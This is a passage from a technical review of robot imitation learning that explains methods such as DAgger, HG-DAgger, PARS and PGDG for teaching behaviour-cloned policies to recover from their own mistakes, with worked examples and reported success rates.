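With action chunking, a robot arm's policy predicts a sequence of movements at once. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use this to avoid computing the movements that would return the arm to the demonstrated path. Their method, PARS, alters the robot's sensed joint positions and gripper state by a small random amount, then requires only the later part of the predicted sequence to match the demonstration. In their tests, the policy predicted 20 steps, and only the last ten had to match. They also trained the policy on the unaltered demonstrations as usual.

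Suppose a joint starts at 30 degrees in the demonstration and turns one degree per step, reaching 50 degrees after 20 steps. PARS changes the starting position to 33 degrees but still requires 41 degrees at step 11, 42 at step 12 and so on. The policy now has to turn the joint 8 degrees in the first 11 steps, instead of 11 degrees. It can do this by turning the joint about 0.73 degrees per step, although no label specifies that rate.

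Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original target for each of the 20 steps. If the targets are movements, the joint turns 20 degrees and ends at 53 degrees, so the error remains. If the targets are positions, the joint has to jump from 33 to 31 degrees in the first step. In the tests, noise augmentation generally produced faster and more abrupt movements than PARS.

Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks from the RLBench collection, with 100 demonstrations per task. The table shows average success rates.

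| Policy | Demonstrations only | Noise augmentation | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT, a transformer variant | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| KDPE, which picks among diffusion outputs | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

PARS improved every average by 7 to 12 percentage points, but these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Park and Lee report the best PARS setting for each task, with 50 test runs per task and a single random seed. If they used the same runs to choose the setting and to measure its success rate, the reported gains are partly due to luck. At a true success rate of 60 percent, the best of four equally good settings would look about 7 points better than it is, and averaging over many tasks would not remove this bias. But Park and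 Lee also chose the settings for noise augmentation task by task, and it gained little or nothing, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of PARS.

Park and Lee also measured recovery directly. They collected situations in which the original policies had strayed far from the demonstrations, then had each policy predict its next 20 steps. The predicted positions generally moved farther from the demonstrated ones without PARS, but with it they ended up closer for four of the six policies. For the other two, both diffusion-based, they still moved away, but much less. The test used predictions rather than executed movements, but they started from errors the policies had actually made.

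Predicting sequences of actions raised the success rate more than any corrective training did. On the same tasks, a plain clone that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 0.5 percent of runs. CCIL, which learns how the system responds to actions and uses this to compute corrective labels, succeeded in only 1.2 percent.

PARS changes what the robot senses about its own body and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. This makes sense while the hand moves through empty space. If the hand is holding a cup, though, the altered example moves the hand but leaves the cup where it was. The tests also used exact object positions instead of camera images, and Park and Lee have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

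### Checking recoveries in a simulator

When a robot pushes or turns an object, small changes in position can have large effects. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, therefore try out each new movement in a physics simulator. Their method, PGDG, starts from one human demonstration of a two-armed task and produces thousands of variants:

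1. It moves the object to a new starting position and moves the demonstrated motion along with it.
2. It varies that motion at random, simulates the entire task and keeps only the runs that succeed.
3. It favors runs that stray far enough from the demonstration to be informative but not so far that success is rare, and removes near-duplicates.
4. It uses the selected runs to decide which variations to try next.

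A successful run can still contain mistakes that a clone would copy, such as pushing a box the wrong way before correcting the mistake. PGDG partly addresses this by finding the moments when the run is farthest from the demonstration and searching for better actions there. It checks each replacement by simulating the rest of the task. It leaves the other recorded actions unchanged, including some that may have caused the deviation.

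Dai and colleagues compared PGDG with data from its first step alone, which adapts the demonstration to new positions without checking or varying the motion. They tested each clone in 40 simulated runs per task.

| Task | Moved demonstrations only | PGDG |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a box | 45% | 78% |
| Pitching a box | 38% | 93% |
| Turning a box | 70% | 97% |
| Passing a bar | 68% | 90% |

On a real robot, success at pitching the box rose from 35 to 82 percent. When Dai and colleagues used the data to adapt GR00T, a large general-purpose robot model, its average success rose from 46 to 77 percent.

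These gains cannot all be credited to better recovery, because PGDG also removes motions that would not have worked, and the tests began from ordinary starting positions rather than partway through a mistake. Producing more data did not reliably help, because many of the extra runs were nearly the same.

### When is the computed action the right one?

*Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts* (Galashov, Merel and Heess, 2022) tested the importance of the action label by changing only the label. The experts were programs that controlled simulated bodies. The researchers slightly altered the recorded states, then either kept the expert's original action or ran the program on the altered state to get a new one. Keeping the original action worked about as well as plain cloning, while using the new action produced good clones from far fewer demonstrations.

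When the expert is a human, engineers need another source for the corrective action. Geometry is good enough for lane keeping because almost any smooth return to the lane is acceptable, and a slightly wrong correction is followed by a new image and another correction. Geometry is also good enough for a robot hand moving in free space. In both cases, engineers know how the machine moves and where it should end up.

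Recovery examples are harder to make for tasks that involve contact. In one task that Dai and colleagues studied, the robot flips a box in less than half a second. If a hand touches the box a few millimeters from the intended point, or slightly too late, it may push in the wrong direction or miss the box. Training on a path with such an error teaches the clone to fail, even if the path looks correct. Testing paths in a simulator catches many of these errors but introduces others. Dai and colleagues simulated a rigid box, while the real cardboard gave way at the edges. Unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure on the real robot.

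In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) distinguish the robot from its surroundings. A robot that plays air hockey can predict how its arm will respond to a command, but not necessarily how the puck will bounce. They penalize the clone during training if small deviations from the demonstrations would grow, rather than making new examples. This uses the kind of knowledge that would have distinguished systems A and B earlier. If engineers can model only the arm, the resulting bound covers only the arm, and only while the puck behaves much as it did in training. A clone can also stay near the demonstrations without finishing the task. In Park and Lee's comparison, Stable-BC did better than the other one-action-at-a-time methods but still succeeded in only 9.8 percent of runs.

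A recording shows only how other people reacted to what the driver really did. If an engineer moves the car half a meter toward the next lane, a driver in that lane might brake or sound the horn, but in the altered recording he carries on as before. If a cyclist has meanwhile come up on the other side, steering straight back could be the worst choice. Bansal and colleagues' collision penalty helps with vehicles whose paths are already known, but the researchers expect that a system will need to practice with simulated traffic for merging and other situations in which drivers respond to each other.

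Written reasoning has no equivalent of the center line. An engineer can replace a correct line in a solution with a wrong one and use the original line as the label, but that label leaves out the step of noticing the error. A random substitution may also be much easier to notice than a plausible mistake made by the model. Where no formula or simulator can provide the right response, engineers need someone who can judge the model's actual mistakes.

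## What does an expert's correction of the learner's own mistakes add?

Noise injection and altered recordings require engineers to guess which mistakes a clone will make. They can avoid guessing by letting the clone act and asking the expert what she would do in the situations it reaches. If the car drifts half a meter to the left, the driver supplies the steering angle she would use from that position. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same 2011 paper as the uTe bound.

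### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger repeats a cycle of driving, labeling and retraining:

1. Start with an empty dataset and an arbitrary policy.
2. Let the expert and the learner share control. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
3. For every situation in these runs, record the action the expert would take, even if the learner was in control.
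4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2, usually with a smaller β.
6. After the last round, test every policy and keep the best one.

β typically starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behavior cloning. In the simplest version, it then drops to 0, and the learner acts alone from the second round on. Decreasing β gradually instead keeps a badly trained learner from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

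The expert's share, β, must become very small before the data show where the learner goes by itself. The learner drives a 100-step run alone with probability (1 − β)¹⁰⁰, which is 37 percent for β = 0.01 and almost zero for β = 0.1. β falls below 0.01 in round 8 if it halves every round, and in round 45 if it shrinks by a tenth every round.

### Why DAgger keeps the old data

A policy trained only on the latest round might learn to fix its predecessor's mistakes but lose the ability to drive in the center of the lane. Ross and colleagues justify training on data from all rounds with a result from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions before knowing how they will turn out. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, which is then scored against the expert's actions in the situations the policy reaches.

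Regret is the difference between the policies' average error on these tests and the average error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A learning method is "no-regret" if this difference shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. One such method is to train on the whole dataset in every round, which picks the policy that would have done best on all the tests so far.

Suppose that four successive policies disagree with the expert in 40, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the situations they each reach, an average of 20 percent. If the best single policy would have disagreed in 5 percent of all those situations, the regret is the difference, 15 percentage points. At least one of the four policies must do at least as well as the average, so its error rate in the situations it reaches is at most 5 + 15 = 20 percent. With enough rounds, the regret almost vanishes, so at least one policy must have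 an error rate near that of the best single policy.

This is the error rate in the uTe bound. DAgger therefore guarantees that the extra cost is at most uTe plus a constant, where e is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected situations. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, or to u²T² if each round contains only a few runs.

The last policy is not guaranteed to be the good one, so DAgger tests them all. The guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which roughly means that training has a single best solution and can find it. This is true of the simple linear models in the original experiments but not of neural networks. If no available policy can match the expert across all the collected situations, e stays high however many rounds there are.

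### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

A clone trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off the track and did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Those 15 rounds, at one lap each, amount to about 50 minutes of labeling at five examples a second. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

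In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The clone often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to one, and adding more recordings did not help. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the expert then labeled those situations with the actions it would take, and later policies learned to jump out of them.

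Letting the learner play alone after the first round gave an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long, and halving β every round gave 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional actions freed Mario when he was stuck, so the data did not mostly show him standing in one spot. Learning was much slower when β shrank by only a tenth each round. The expert still controlled 14 percent of the steps in round 20, and the policy was still improving.

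DAgger helped less in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. It identified 85.5 percent of letters correctly, compared with 83.6 percent for ordinary training. Each guess became only a small part of the input for the next letter, so a wrong guess changed that input little.

### Letting a person take over

A program can label any situation, but a person finds it hard to give good steering angles without controlling the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* that people normally steer by watching the effect of what they just did, but when the learner drives alone, the human expert's steering has no effect. When control switches at random between her and the learner, the car responds to only some of her actions, which feels like a delay and may lead her to overcorrect. A partly trained policy can also cause an accident, and she has to label every step,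 including the many where the learner is doing fine.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the expert watches the learner drive and takes over when she thinks the situation is becoming unsafe. She steers back to safety, then returns control to the learner. The computer records her actions only while she is driving. Engineers add these recordings to the original demonstrations, retrain the policy and repeat.

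Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to avoid. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 examples, then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. They also tested each policy for about a kilometer in a real car with simulated obstacles. The clone left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to be statistically meaningful.

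The DAgger baseline was also at a disadvantage because its β started at 0.85 and had fallen only to 0.44 by the fifth round, which kept control switching rapidly between the person and the policy. The experiment is better evidence against this kind of switching than against DAgger as a whole.

HG-DAgger depends on a person who can recognize danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't. Reacting early also limits what the data can teach. If the driver always takes over when the car drifts 30 centimeters, the data contain no examples of returning from a full meter, which the car may reach after deployment, when nobody is there to take over.

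### Which part of a correction should the learner copy?

In DAgger, the expert labels every situation, including those in which the learner is making a mistake. When the expert instead takes over control, the moments before the takeover have no expert labels. The recording of those moments contains only the learner's actions, and copying them would reinforce the mistake. HG-DAgger therefore discards them and keeps the expert's recovery, much as noise injection leaves the disturbance out of the labels.

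Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared training on all the recorded steps with training on only the original demonstrations and the corrections. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put two strawberries in a bowl, and the starting policy succeeded 53.2 percent of the time. After one round of 25 corrected episodes, the policy trained on all the steps had a success rate of 0.4 percent, and the policy trained on only the demonstrations and corrections had a success rate of 75.6 percent. After four rounds, the rates were 10.8 and 92.8 percent.

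The learner's own steps were much less harmful in a second task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio. Training on all the data scored 70.8 percent after one round, compared with 51.6 percent for training without the learner's steps. After four rounds, the scores were 88.0 and 90.0 percent. Most steps before a takeover may be good, and the fridge policy started from a large pretrained model, which may have made it less sensitive to the bad ones. Discarding the learner's steps is safer, but it sometimes removes useful data.

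Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, studied warehouse robots that can also see through ceiling cameras. They let the policy drive until it was more than 50 centimeters from a demonstrated path. A route-planning program then took over from some point after the robot had begun to stray and drove it back to within 5 centimeters of the path. They kept only this return as additional training data. In a task that required choosing a route around blocked aisles, adding six return segments raised the success rate from 77.8 to 100 percent. The same amount of further training without them gave 75 percent.

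Six examples are surprisingly few, but they did more than teach the robot to return to its path. In the demonstrations, a slight turn always came before a crossing to another aisle, so the policy's choice of crossing was based on the robot's heading, a form of the copycat problem. The return segments contained slight turns without a crossing, so the policy had to use the ceiling cameras instead. Corrections can therefore remove a misleading cue as well as fill a gap in coverage. Each result comes from a single training run, though the success rate was also 100 percent with 12, 24 and 48 segments.

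Engineers must also decide where a correction should end. If it stops too early, the learner may fail again immediately, and if it continues to the end of the task, the expert wastes time on steps the learner can already do. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) chooses the endpoint by testing whether the learner can continue after an AI agent demonstrates a repair in a simulator. If it can't, the simulator returns to the point where the agent stopped, and the agent demonstrates more. The learner never trains on its own failed attempts.

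After further training with this method, a robot policy completed 88 of 100 test scenes, compared with 78 after the same amount of further training on the original data. In an earlier experiment with a different policy, 26 short repairs raised the number of successes from 102 to 112 out of 130. Either gain could be due to chance, but success rose in both experiments, and neither required a person to operate the robot.

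### A hundred demonstrations or a hundred corrections?

In their main experiment, Ai and colleagues compared corrections with more expert data on eight tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots. For each task, they trained a starting policy on 75 or 100 demonstrations, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 episodes in which the policy acted and an operator took over when necessary. They collected the correction episodes in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round.

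| Task | Starting policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 correction episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Fridge and radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Inserting a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Boxing books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Making popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
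| Turning on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |

On average, the demonstrations raised success by 32.7 percentage points and the corrections by 68.3. Each real-robot figure comes from only 25 test runs, so individual rows are uncertain, but corrections did better on all eight tasks, usually by a wide margin. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because the policies trained only on the steps the operator controlled, and a correction episode therefore added fewer new examples than a full demonstration would have.

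The two options had the same number of episodes, but they may not have taken the same human effort. An operator has to watch a correction episode from beginning to end, even if she controls the robot for only a few seconds of it. Time in control fell by 72 percent between the first round and the fourth, but Ai and colleagues did not measure the operator's total time. Corrections also require repeated retraining, which took about seven hours per round on eight high-end processors for the largest policies. The experiment shows that corrections are worth more than demonstrations per episode, but not that they are worth more per hour spent.

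In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene, but a program with access to the simulator's internal state made the corrections. Those results therefore provide little evidence about how well people correct robots. For the real tasks, the team built control arms that move with the robot while the policy is acting. An operator who grabs the arms starts from the robot's current position, which makes it easier to correct a robot they weren't driving.

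It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning to recover. The corrections clustered at the hardest moments, such as lifting a basket by both handles, whereas much of each new demonstration covered steps the policy could already do. Extra demonstrations of only the hard steps might have produced some of the same improvement. Operators also often took over before anything had gone wrong, which teaches a policy more about avoiding failures than recovering from them. All the tests began from ordinary starting positions, so they can't separate these effects.

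A single round of corrections may provide most of the benefit. In simulation, the team also collected all 100 corrections from the starting policy and retrained once. The resulting policy scored 89.2 percent on the strawberries, 3.6 points below the four-round version, and 80.0 percent on the fridge and radio, 10 points below. The 10-point difference is especially uncertain because the single-round policy's score ranged from 54 to 90 percent across different sets of starting positions.

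### Practicing recovery on purpose

An operator who takes over often finishes the step from wherever the robot is. Hu and colleagues wanted more examples of backing out and trying again. Their method, RaC, gives operators fixed rules for interventions so that the data include both kinds of correction.

RaC had higher success rates than training on either full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeout box. It also improved faster as the amount of data grew. This is probably because the ordinary demonstrations already give the policy many examples of what to do from familiar positions. Once it learns to return to a familiar position, it can reuse what it learned from those demonstrations, whereas finishing from an awkward position may require a new solution each time.

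Ge and colleagues collected recovery demonstrations faster by filming people using their own hands. They added 300 of these human recoveries per task, which took about 35 minutes to record, to the 50 robot recoveries described earlier. Success from failure positions rose from 52.5 to 85 percent. Spending the same time on 30 more robot recoveries raised it to only 60 percent.

The network uses the human films to learn something more general than hand movements, namely whether the current situation calls for recovery and how much corrective movement remains over a short period. If recovery is needed, the prediction influences the robot's action, but the network learns the direction and the details of contact from the robot's own recordings. Mixing in the human films without this design gave 71.2 percent.

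The robot recoveries were still essential. With 300 human recoveries and no robot recoveries, success from failure positions was only 8.8 percent. Part of the gain came from having more films of any kind, since adding 300 films of people succeeding at the tasks raised the success rate from 52.5 to 65 percent.

Ge and colleagues chose the failure positions themselves, so their method depends on guessing which mistakes matter. Staged failures worked less well for Vierling and colleagues, who report, without giving figures, that recoveries from staged starting points made the policy worse on a real four-legged robot. Staging failures is much faster than waiting for the learner to fail, but checking that they resemble the learner's real failures requires some recordings of those.

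### When should interaction help, in theory?

Foster and colleagues prove that in some tasks no interactive method, including learning from corrections, can improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss by more than a constant factor, even though the expert can easily recover from any mistake.

For example, suppose the learner knows everything except how the expert steers in snow, and it snows in one drive out of a thousand. Letting the learner drive does not make snow more frequent, so the learner has to wait for a snowy drive whether it is watching the expert or asking her questions.

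Interaction can still help a great deal in particular tasks, and Foster and colleagues construct one with only two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated, partly random pattern that takes many demonstrations to learn. Her second action, which can make up for a bad first one, follows a simple rule. A simplified version goes like this:

- At the first step, the learner faces one of a thousand junctions, and each has its own correct turn. Knowing the turn at one junction says nothing about the others.
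- A wrong turn always leads to the same side street, where turning right leads to the destination at no extra cost.
- The expert never takes a wrong turn, so her demonstrations never show the side street.

A clone has to see most of the thousand junctions before it can drive reliably. A DAgger learner takes a wrong turn in one of its first drives, asks the expert what to do and learns to turn right after a mistake. It can then reach the destination from every junction, even though it still doesn't know most of the correct turns. In the full construction, the number of demonstrations a clone needs can grow without limit while the DAgger learner still needs only a few interactive runs.

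Recovery is useful here because it is easier to learn than the original behavior. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but Mario may be a natural case. Timing a jump before an obstacle takes some precision, while a player stuck against one only has to jump. If recovery were as hard to learn as perfect driving, the expert's corrections would help much less.

Interaction can also help by taking the learner to informative situations that the expert never visits. Foster and colleagues describe a task with two possible experts, in which one special situation would reveal which of them the learner is copying. Neither expert goes there, so demonstrations don't include it, and DAgger doesn't find it because its learner tries to go where the expert goes. A method that deliberately visits it needs only a few runs. Standard correction methods don't do this, and on a real road,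 seeking out unusual situations to ask the expert about them could be dangerous.

The expert can also tell the learner how much worse each alternative to the right action would be, so the learner can concentrate on avoiding serious mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that learning from this information can be far more efficient than learning only what the expert would do, but only if the learner can ask in the situations it reaches itself. In their example, adding the same information to ordinary demonstrations gives no such advantage.

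The large gains that Ai and colleagues found are consistent with these results, because the theorem assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly. A robot that copies a person's continuous movements from 100 demonstrations doesn't meet that condition. Foster and colleagues also expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that their assumptions leave out.

### When the expert cannot recover either

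If the car is in a ditch, the driver's steering angle won't get it out. DAgger's guarantee can then be no better than the quadratic bound for plain cloning. The kart game avoided this difficulty by putting the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

Expert labels can even do harm when they come from situations where no action makes any difference. An untrained learner may spend most of its early drives in the ditch, and the new policy then has to fit hundreds of such examples. This could make a small network worse at steering on the road.

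Engineers with a simulator can screen out situations the expert cannot recover from. Zhang describes a system, Kintsugi-VLA, that returns to moments from failed runs and has an expert program attempt recovery from each one several times. The share of successful attempts indicates where recovery is possible and helps the system choose where to start its demonstrations. Nobody can repeat the same near-accident ten times with a human expert in a real car, so the choice there depends on the expert's judgment.

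An expert may have poor judgment in the situations that a learner's mistakes create. A driver who never skids has little practice at getting out of a skid, and a clone that copies her corrections will copy her errors too. Engineers may then need a different expert for the recoveries, such as a stunt driver or a planning program.

When a mistake can't be undone, a correction is useful only if it comes before the mistake. For example, an expert driver who takes over while the car is still on the road shows the learner how to avoid going into a ditch.

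## Do imperfect demonstrations make a clone more robust?

Corrections take an expert's time, but many engineers already have recordings in which something went wrong, such as drives by beginners, missed grasps and test runs of earlier policies. Filtering usually removes these recordings, but they may be worth keeping if they help a clone recover from its own mistakes.

People who make mistakes get into situations the expert avoids, so their recordings cover situations missing from the expert's, and some also show them correcting the mistakes. Even a drive that ends in a ditch shows what the driver's steering led to, and the car would respond the same way to anyone's steering. But a clone may copy the mistakes, or get conflicting examples of what to do in the same situation.

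### Ninety good drives and ten bad ones

In the earlier filtering example, ten of 100 drives drifted half a meter off center and returned. Suppose all 100 cover the same straight stretch of road, and each of the ten drifts begins when a distracted driver steers left from the center. In the other 90 drives, the driver steers straight. The data then contain 90 good examples and ten bad ones at the center, but only the ten corrections at the off-center position.

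Assume that the clone reproduces the proportions in its training data. Engineers have four options:

- **Remove the ten bad drives.** The clone steers straight from the center but learns nothing about the off-center position.
- **Mix all the drives equally.** The clone steers left from the center 10 percent of the time and always steers back afterwards.
- **Give the bad drives a tenth of the normal weight.** The clone steers left 1.1 percent of the time. It still always steers back, because no other examples compete with the corrections.
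- **Weight each action separately.** The clone learns from the corrections and ignores the left turns, provided that someone can tell them apart.

The best option depends on whether the mistake can be undone. Suppose each clone also slips by itself in 1 percent of steps, as in the earlier 100-step example. A clone that has learned the correction returns after one step, while the filtered clone, in the worst case, never returns. The last column shows the results when the left side has a ditch from which no clone can return.

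| Training data | Slips per step in the center | Steps off course out of 100, no ditch | Steps off course out of 100, ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drives removed | 1.0% | 37 | 37 |
| Plain mixing | 10.9% | 10 | 92 |
| Bad drives at a tenth of the weight | 2.1% | 2 | 59 |
| Only the bad actions removed | 1.0% | 1 | 37 |

Filtering out whole drives is the worst of the four options when there is no ditch, but it ties for the best when there is one. Plain mixing is by far the worst option with a ditch.

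The example makes low weights look safer than they are, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation and may fit rare examples poorly. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) shows that the clone's loss on one behavior can be as high as its overall loss divided by that behavior's share of the data. With plain mixing, the ten corrections are one eleventh of the examples, so the loss on them can be 11 times the overall loss. At a tenth of the weight, it can be 92 times.

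### What the theory says about bad actions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, study cloning from a mixture of expert runs and imperfect ones. For a task with T steps and S situations, and N runs in total, they prove that the clone's shortfall against the expert is at most, up to a constant factor,

(share of imperfect runs) × (expert's reward − imperfect runs' reward) + ST² ln N / N.

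The second term shrinks as engineers collect more runs, but the first does not. If a tenth of the runs are imperfect, and those runs succeed 55 percent of the time compared with the expert's 95 percent, the first term stays at 4 percentage points however large the dataset grows. Li and colleagues show that some tasks have such a floor, which comes from bad actions in situations that the expert also visits, like the ten left turns from the center.

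If the imperfect runs never visit the expert's situations, the guarantee is the same as for cloning the expert alone. Such data could still help the clone return to the expert's path, but the guarantee wouldn't reflect this because the analysis counts only what the clone does while on that path.

Li and colleagues combined a single expert run with two kinds of extra data in experiments with simulated walking and running robots. Cloning the plain mixture worked better than cloning the expert run alone when the extra data came from a learning program's practice runs, many of which had reached expert level. It worked worse when the extra data included expert runs with noise added to the actions, which resembles noise injection with the wrong labels.

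They also trained a classifier to recognize expert actions and gave more weight to the recorded actions it rated as expert-like. This did well with both kinds of extra data. However, they prove that if the classifier treats every situation separately, it gives zero weight to everything missing from the expert's data, so the result is the same as filtering. A smoother classifier can recognize a good action in a slightly different situation, but it could still reject the return from half a meter off center because the expert is never there.

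### A maze in which filtering did poorly

Filtering can remove too much of the demonstrations' coverage, as Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*. In a simulated maze, a point-shaped robot had to travel between random start and goal positions without hitting a wall. The researchers had 50 smooth paths from one planning program and 5,000 jittery paths from another that needed less computation. They tested each policy 1,000 times.

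| Training | Success | Roughness (average squared acceleration) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth paths only | 57.5% | 31.9 |
| Weighted mixture | 99.4% | 62.2 |
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | 99.5% | 31.0 |

The mixture nearly eliminated failures but made the robot's movement about twice as rough. The jittery paths were inefficient, but they covered parts of the maze that 50 smooth paths could not. Filtering removed 99 percent of the data, so this is an extreme case, and the gain probably came more from broader coverage than from examples of recovery. In a similar test with a simulated robot arm among shelves and other obstacles, success rates were 46.0, 59.9 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

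### Using poor data at only some noise levels

The method of Wei and colleagues uses the way a diffusion policy learns to get the coverage of the jittery paths without their roughness. During training, the network learns to predict a recorded sequence of actions from a copy with random noise added. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in stages to leave a usable sequence of actions.

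At high noise levels, only the broad shape of a path is visible, so the network learns which route to take. At low levels, the route is already clear, and the network learns details such as how smoothly to move. Suppose two paths differ by a wobble of 1 centimeter at some point. After noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters is added, even an ideal observer of that point would identify the path correctly only 52 percent of the time. If the paths followed routes a meter apart, the observer would almost never be wrong.

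The researchers therefore use the smooth paths at every noise level, but the jittery paths only above a chosen level, where they look the same as the smooth ones. To find this threshold, engineers can train a classifier to predict which dataset a noisy sequence came from, then choose the lowest noise level at which its predictions are no longer reliable. The rest of the training process can stay the same.

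As a check, the team trained a policy on only jittery paths above the threshold and only smooth paths below it. The policy succeeded 99.0 percent of the time and moved as smoothly as before. It had learned its routes from the jittery paths and its style of movement from the smooth ones.

The rule can also be reversed. If the movements in a dataset are good but the plan is wrong, engineers can use the data only at low noise levels. The researchers tested this with a robot that had to put red blocks in the left bin and blue blocks in the right one, using 50 correct demonstrations and 200 with the colors swapped.

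| Training | Blocks placed in either bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Swapped demonstrations only | 83.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Weighted mixture | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Swapped data at low noise only | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

Here, ordinary mixing cut overall success by almost two thirds, even though the correct demonstrations had 90 percent of the weight. The clone got better at handling blocks but worse at choosing bins. Filtering kept the bin choices correct but removed the grasping practice. Using the swapped data at low noise gave the clone that practice without teaching it the wrong bins.

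The method needs someone to first divide the data into good and poor sets, and it does not yet handle datasets whose camera images differ from those the robot will see. Neither the maze test nor the sorting test started the robot in the middle of a failure, so the results show that poor data can improve general competence but provide only indirect evidence about recovery.

### The case for removing poor data

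The robomimic study (2021), which includes recordings by six operators of differing skill, lists the dependence on demonstration quality among its main lessons. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) argues that good data keep a policy in situations like those in the demonstrations, and finds that a greater variety of situations does not always help.

More recent projects have also gained from removing data. According to Wei and colleagues, the Dexora system improved when its developers discarded 80 percent of the demonstrations based on how smooth the movements were. In the maze, by contrast, the rough paths were valuable. The difference may be that the filtered Dexora data still covered the task, while 50 smooth paths did not cover the maze. Parekh and colleagues note that the developers of OpenVLA, a large robot model, greatly reduced the share of DROID recordings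 in its training data to improve performance.

Automatic weighting does not replace knowing which data are good. Parekh and colleagues tested Remix, a method meant to improve skills the clone has learned poorly by giving more weight to data on which its loss is high compared with that of a reference policy. Remix generally helped when every demonstration was good but some skills were rare. With 10 demonstrations of moving a slider and 20 of opening a drawer, for example, it significantly improved the slider task but made the drawer task worse.

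Methods such as Remix can give poor demonstrations the extra weight meant for neglected skills, because the clone copies both badly. In simulated tasks where a third of the demonstrations were poor, Remix lowered success in all five test conditions, significantly in four. In a separate experiment with the same proportions, it raised the weight of the poor data from 33 percent to 53 percent on a block-picking task and to 50 percent on the slider and drawer tasks.

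Parekh and colleagues instead estimated the lowest loss that a clone could reach on each part of the data and used that as the reference. This reduced the weight of the poor data to about 6 percent on both sets of tasks. On block picking, success was higher than with Remix for all three block positions, and the difference was statistically significant for two. The improvement on the slider and drawer was too small to be significant. The method still requires the demonstrations to be grouped beforehand, and it measures how well the clone imitates rather than how often it succeeds.

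### An expert that starts where the clone has wandered

The ten distracted drivers in the example happened to steer back well. Engineers can arrange for this by letting an imperfect policy get into trouble and having a better one finish the task. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, did so without human corrections. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, PLD, has three stages:

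1. Freeze the existing model and train a small second network to adjust its actions. The second network learns by trial and error, with a reward only for completing the task, until the combination is an expert at that task.
2. Let the original model act alone for a random number of steps, then switch on the second network and record how the combination finishes the task.
3. Train the original model on the successful recordings from all tasks by ordinary cloning.

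An expert that always starts from the beginning solves the task smoothly and in nearly the same way each time, so its recordings, like the careful driver's, include few examples of recovering from mistakes. Starting the expert from states where the original model has strayed adds recordings of situations that model is likely to reach.

An experiment on a real robot arm compared three sets of 200 demonstrations for picking up a cube. The model trained on PLD data succeeded in 30 of 30 runs. The model trained on data from another expert trained by trial and error succeeded in 16, and the one trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 10. The two weaker models often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Only the PLD data included such situations, and the model trained on them moved the cube out of the corner before grasping it. On a second task, inserting a peg, all three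 models succeeded every time.

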